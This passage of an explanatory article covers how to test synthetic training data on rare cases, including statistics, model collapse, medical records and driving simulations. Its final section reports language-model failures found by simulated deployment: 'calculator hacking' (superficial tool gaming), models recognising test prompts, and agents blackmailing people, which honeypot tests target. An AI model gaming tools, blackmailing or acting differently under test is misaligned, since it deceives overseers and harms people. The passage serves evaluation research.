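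Developers can instead use a small classifier to look for the traces. If it can separate the real training images from the synthetic ones, the disease model could too. The developers can then generate healthy images, keep them out of training, and run them through the disease model. If the model flags many more of these than of real healthy images, and a radiologist agrees that they show no disease, it is probably responding to the generator's traces.

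## Rare and safety-critical cases

Developers want synthetic data most for rare cases, because they have too few real examples to train on, but this also leaves them too few to test on. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts safety-critical interactions at less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about one second per hour, and nobody can stage near-crashes in large numbers. Hospitals have the same problem with rare diseases. Every real case they keep for testing is one fewer for training the generator.

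### Too few cases to test on

Suppose a hospital has 40 test X-rays of a rare disease. The real-only baseline detects 28 of them, and a model trained with added synthetic images detects 32. The new model finds six cases that the baseline missed and misses two that the baseline found. The other 32 cases don't help to choose between the models, because both gave the same answer. If the models were equally good, each of the eight disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two would be

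p = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ ≈ 0.29

where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight heads in eight tosses. Sensitivity has risen from 70% to 80%, but luck could easily explain it.

The result also doesn't show that the synthetic images failed. Even if they truly gained 15% of such cases and lost 5%, a test with 40 cases would reach the usual significance level only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the hospital would need roughly 170 cases. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, it would need X-rays from about 170,000 patients.

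For a safety-critical system, developers often need to show that failures are rare. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that detects all 40 rare cases might therefore still miss about 7% of such cases in future. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A simulator could run 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting bound would apply to the failure rate in simulation.

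Synthetic cases cannot make up for a shortage of real cases in a test set. SYNTHIA's *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most* describes synthetic patients with β-thalassaemia, a rare inherited blood disorder. A single centre often treats only 50 to 100 people with the disorder, and SYNTHIA reports that adding synthetic patients could substantially increase statistical power. That increase would be misleading if researchers analysed the synthetic patients as though they were new patients. Using ten near copies of each of the 40 X-rays would turn six gains and two losses into 60 and 20, and the p-value would drop from 0.29 to about 0.00001, although the hospital had no data from any new patient. SYNTHIA's other suggestions, such as using synthetic patients to plan a trial, don't have this problem.

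### What a generator can add

A generator fitted to a handful of cases can recombine their features, but it can't learn from them about variants they don't include. That information has to come from earlier training, physics or experts. The crude dark patches in the collapsed-lung example helped because whoever wrote the program knew where air collects in the chest.

*M4World* (2026) presents a driving-video generator and shows how much earlier training can contribute. The generator's developers wanted a detector to recognise trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. The generator had already learned from ordinary driving what roads, weather and traffic look like, so the developers adapted it with a few clips and used it to place the trucks in new scenes.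 They then mixed 500 synthetic clips with 50,000 real ones. The detector's sensitivity to these trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, or from 1 to 69 of the 99 test examples.

A gain that large is unlikely to be luck, but the 99 examples come from so few clips that they probably show the same few vehicles repeatedly. That makes them weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a truck with a different load. If the developers also used any of those clips to adapt the generator, the score is inflated. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a detector trained on many repeats of the few real clips, which would have taken almost no extra work.

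*OpenLongTail* (2026) uses its generator for a less demanding task. It starts from video of unusual events and generates the views that other cameras on the car would have recorded. After training on these views, a driving model's average score in simulations of 53 rare events rose from 0.534 to 0.748, compared with 0.764 after training on real footage from several cameras. The model had no collisions, but by the 3/n rule, 53 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of more than 5%.

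Experts can also choose which hazards to simulate. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) simulated 13 categories of high-risk situation and report that driving performance in difficult real scenes improved by about 50%. Their test was open-loop, meaning that the model proposed a path for a recorded drive but its proposals did not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plan, so an early mistake can lead to a worse one.

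The benefit of a synthetic hazard depends on the model being trained. *CriticalScenes* (2026) used synthetic near-collisions to train two planners, the programs that choose a car's path, and the closed-loop benefit differed substantially between them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* found that each planner improved most on scenes generated to exploit its weaknesses. A road safety expert who watched the scenes could judge whether they were possible, but not which planner would benefit most from training on them.

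Checking whether generated scenes are possible still matters. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator steered towards dangerous scenes may produce physically implausible ones or repeat a narrow set of hazards. A planner could then get better at handling synthetic hazards without becoming safer on the road.

### How rare cases disappear

Generators can also lose rare cases that were in their training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive generations of models, each trained on the previous generation's output, gradually lose information about the real world, starting with rare cases.

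This happens even if the generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose each generation produces 1,000 examples for the next. A case with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in the first batch. If it doesn't appear, it cannot return, because no later generator is trained on it.

| Original frequency | Chance of loss after 1 batch | After 5 batches | After 10 batches |
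|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the models became worse at predicting real text. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every generation's training data, predictions worsened only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data rather than five, so the retained text may not be the only reason for the smaller decline.

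The main reply is that developers don't throw away their real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the most alarming predictions assume each generation's data completely replaces the last. If synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead, average error stays bounded. They also found eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature, which helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether the same graph shows a collapse. But they concede much of the point about rare cases, since they expect some to be lost and think it unclear how many or how quickly.

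Later work has strengthened both sides. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a simple generator, a bell curve refitted in each round to all the data so far. They prove that it converges on the true distribution if and only if

Σₜ (real share of batch t) × (batch t as a share of all data so far) = ∞

Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks like 1/t, so a real share that shrinks like 1/log t is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. Convergence can be very slow when nearly all the new data is synthetic. The result is reassuring about averages, but it concerns a bell curve, which is fully described by its centre and spread, so it doesn't cover a separate, rare kind of case.

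Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied a separate kind of case, using small pictures of clothes. In one set of experiments, 20% of the real pictures showed bags and the rest showed T-shirts. Each generator trained on 72 fresh real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. A series of six rounds counted as a failure if the share of typical-looking bags ended below half its original level. About 9% of the series failed. When the researchers also added random noise to the synthetic pictures' internal codes, 35% failed, even though more than half of the training pictures were still real.

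Counting the pictures labelled "bag" would not have revealed the loss. In the same study, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, although typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Altered T-shirts were replacing them in the "bag" category. A person looking through those pictures might well have noticed. These generators were tiny, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a large model would behave, but the result shows that fresh real data in every round does not by itself protect a rare case.

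*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping some real data in every round and reducing the synthetic share when rare cases get worse. Developers can follow the second recommendation only if they have enough real rare cases to notice the decline.

### Rare diagnoses in hospital records

In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?*, Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024) used both expert judgement and a downstream test to evaluate synthetic records of rare diagnoses. When patients leave hospital, staff read the discharge summary and assign a standard code to each condition and procedure. Programs that do this automatically do poorly on codes that are rare in their training data.

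The researchers chose 114 codes with fewer than 100 examples each among 110,442 real summaries. They took the code lists of real patients who had these conditions, varied them slightly, and had GPT-3.5 write summaries to match. For the 16 codes with no real training examples, they swapped the code into the list of a patient who had a closely related code. This produced 9,606 synthetic summaries.

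Four clinicians rated ten synthetic and ten real summaries from 1 to 5, without being told which were which, although they could tell.

| What the clinicians rated | Real summaries | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions described correctly | 4.35 | 4.53 |
| Useful supporting detail on rare conditions | 4.68 | 3.00 |
| Believable patient | 4.75 | 3.15 |
| Believable course of events in hospital | 4.78 | 2.25 |
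| Acceptable for clinical use | 4.55 | 2.23 |

The clinicians complained that GPT-3.5 copied out its list of diagnoses, in phrases such as "anaemia, which was unspecified". It gave impacted ear wax the same prominence as critical conditions and presented the complications of one patient's diabetes as unrelated facts. The clinicians often disagreed on exact scores, but on average they rated the synthetic summaries poorly as documents.

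The researchers then trained three coding programs with and without the synthetic summaries. They measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of assigned codes that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The overall score below gives every prediction equal weight, so common codes dominate it. The score for rare codes gives each of the 114 codes equal weight.

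| Program | Overall F1, without and with synthetic data | F1 on rare codes, without and with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 53.7 → 53.5 | 6.6 → 11.9 |
| LAAT | 57.3 → 57.2 | 14.5 → 15.0 |
| Multi-Res CNN | 55.7 → 54.7 | 13.9 → 17.7 |

A developer who looked only at the overall score would have rejected the synthetic summaries, and so would a clinician asked whether they were fit for use. Only the clinicians' ratings of whether a summary described the rare condition correctly gave a reason to expect the improvement. Of all their ratings, these were the closest to label faithfulness.

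The improvement was modest, and LAAT's gain could easily be chance. LAAT's score fell when the researchers gave every prediction of a rare code equal weight. Nobody trained a program on repeated copies of the real summaries, so some of the benefit may have come from making the rare codes more frequent. The synthetic summaries hardly worked for codes with no real examples. One program correctly predicted one such code, for a type of jaw fracture. GPT-3.5's general knowledge seems to have helped mainly when there were at least a few real cases to supplement.

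### Groups hidden within an average

For *WheelPose*, Huang and colleagues tested a standard program for finding people and their joints on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users. Training on simulated wheelchair users raised its score for finding people from 35.2 to 69.5 and for locating joints from 63.1 to 67.9. Training on simulated people without wheelchairs lowered the two scores to 31.0 and 53.3. The improvement therefore depended on the wheelchairs and seated poses, not just on having more synthetic images.

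Some losses don't show in the averages. With the new training data, the percentage of ankles the program located rose from about 44% to 78%, but the percentage of hips fell from about 80% to 65%, probably because wheelchairs hide them. More seriously, the program marks legs on people who have none, placing them where a wheelchair user's legs would usually be. The original program also did badly on these people, but it made a different error.

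All the simulated people had four limbs, and all 13 wheelchair users who rated the simulated motions had spinal cord injuries. The researchers also interviewed two wheelchair users who had each lost a leg, and both proposed a skeleton that matched the user's own body. People with the relevant experience could identify the missing group without anyone training a model, but developers have to think to ask them.

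An average score can hide a large change in performance on a rare case. When the detector's sensitivity to the tree-hauling trucks rose from 1% to 70%, its average score on ordinary objects only went from 66.7 to 66.8. A change that made the detector miss such trucks again could affect the average just as little. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) calls for checks of coverage in each subgroup, since a generator can drop a minority while its overall scores stay good.

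Such checks bring back the problem of small numbers, because each subgroup has fewer cases than the whole. A developer who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level also has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing only the most important subgroups, chosen in advance, reduces that risk, and experts are well placed to choose them.

### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models have an advantage over hospitals because they can collect enormous numbers of real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. LLM judges then count failures of 20 kinds. The requests are a fair sample of ordinary use, and models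 recognise them as tests much less often than they do traditional test prompts.

Outside researchers have no access to these private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of them. The failure rates differed from those in real use of the released models by a factor of about three on average, which is close enough to separate common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures linked to agents, because WildChat is mostly short chats.

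The 3/n rule limits this method too. As Sheahan and Carroll note, a failure with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. If none appears, the rate could still be that high, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of showing that new training data had cut a failure from 3 to 1 per 100,000, developers would need more than 700,000 replies from each model. The judge must also have a very low false-positive rate. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would report ten false failures for every three real ones at a true rate of 3 in 100,000.

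Testing on more conversations cannot correct for an unrealistic test setup. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", superficially using web search as if it were a calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction, mainly because their test setup differed from the real product. Across all 20 kinds of failure, their forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The forecasts were more useful for detecting change, correctly predicting the direction 84% of the time for failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common.

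Auditing simulated replies can also find failures that nobody has named. The researchers showed that such an audit would have revealed calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, before its release. But ordinary conversations give an agent few chances to blackmail anyone, so the method cannot replace honeypot tests.

### How much weight to give the experts

When a test is too small to settle a question, what developers believed beforehand matters more. For the hospital with 40 cases, compare the hypothesis that synthetic images produce three gains for every loss with the hypothesis that they make no difference. Six gains and two losses multiply the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by

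(0.75⁶ × 0.25²) / 0.5⁸ ≈ 2.8

If an expert checks the images and puts the odds that they help at 4 to 1, the test raises those odds to about 11 to 1. If the expert instead puts the odds at 4 to 1 against, they are still about 1.4 to 1 against after the test, and the hospital would probably discard the images. With four times as many cases in the same proportions, the test would multiply the odds by 66, and the hospital would keep the images whichever odds the expert gave. Expert judgement should therefore count for more when cases are rare, as long as it is informative.

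Experts, too, have seen few rare cases. A doctor with 2,000 new patients a year would see a disease that affects one in 10,000 of them about once every five years, and might reject a synthetic example that was unusual but correct. Automatic filters can make the same mistake. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) concerns filters that compare synthetic samples with a limited local set of real ones and can therefore discard valid rare cases as low quality.

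A case that is rare in a dataset may be familiar to the right expert. Wheelchair users know how they move, even if few of them appear in public datasets, and a centre that treats 50 β-thalassaemia patients has far more experience of the disease than most hospitals. Experts can also judge some cases without having seen many like them. A clinician can check whether a summary describes a rare fracture correctly without having treated one, and an engineer can recognise a swerve that no car could make.

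Limited experience matters more when experts have to judge how common each variant is or whether a set contains all of them. They can consult published case reports and colleagues elsewhere, who may also have test cases to share. Five hospitals with 34 cases each could pool them to run the test for which one hospital's 40 cases were too few, provided the generator was not trained on data from any of those patients.
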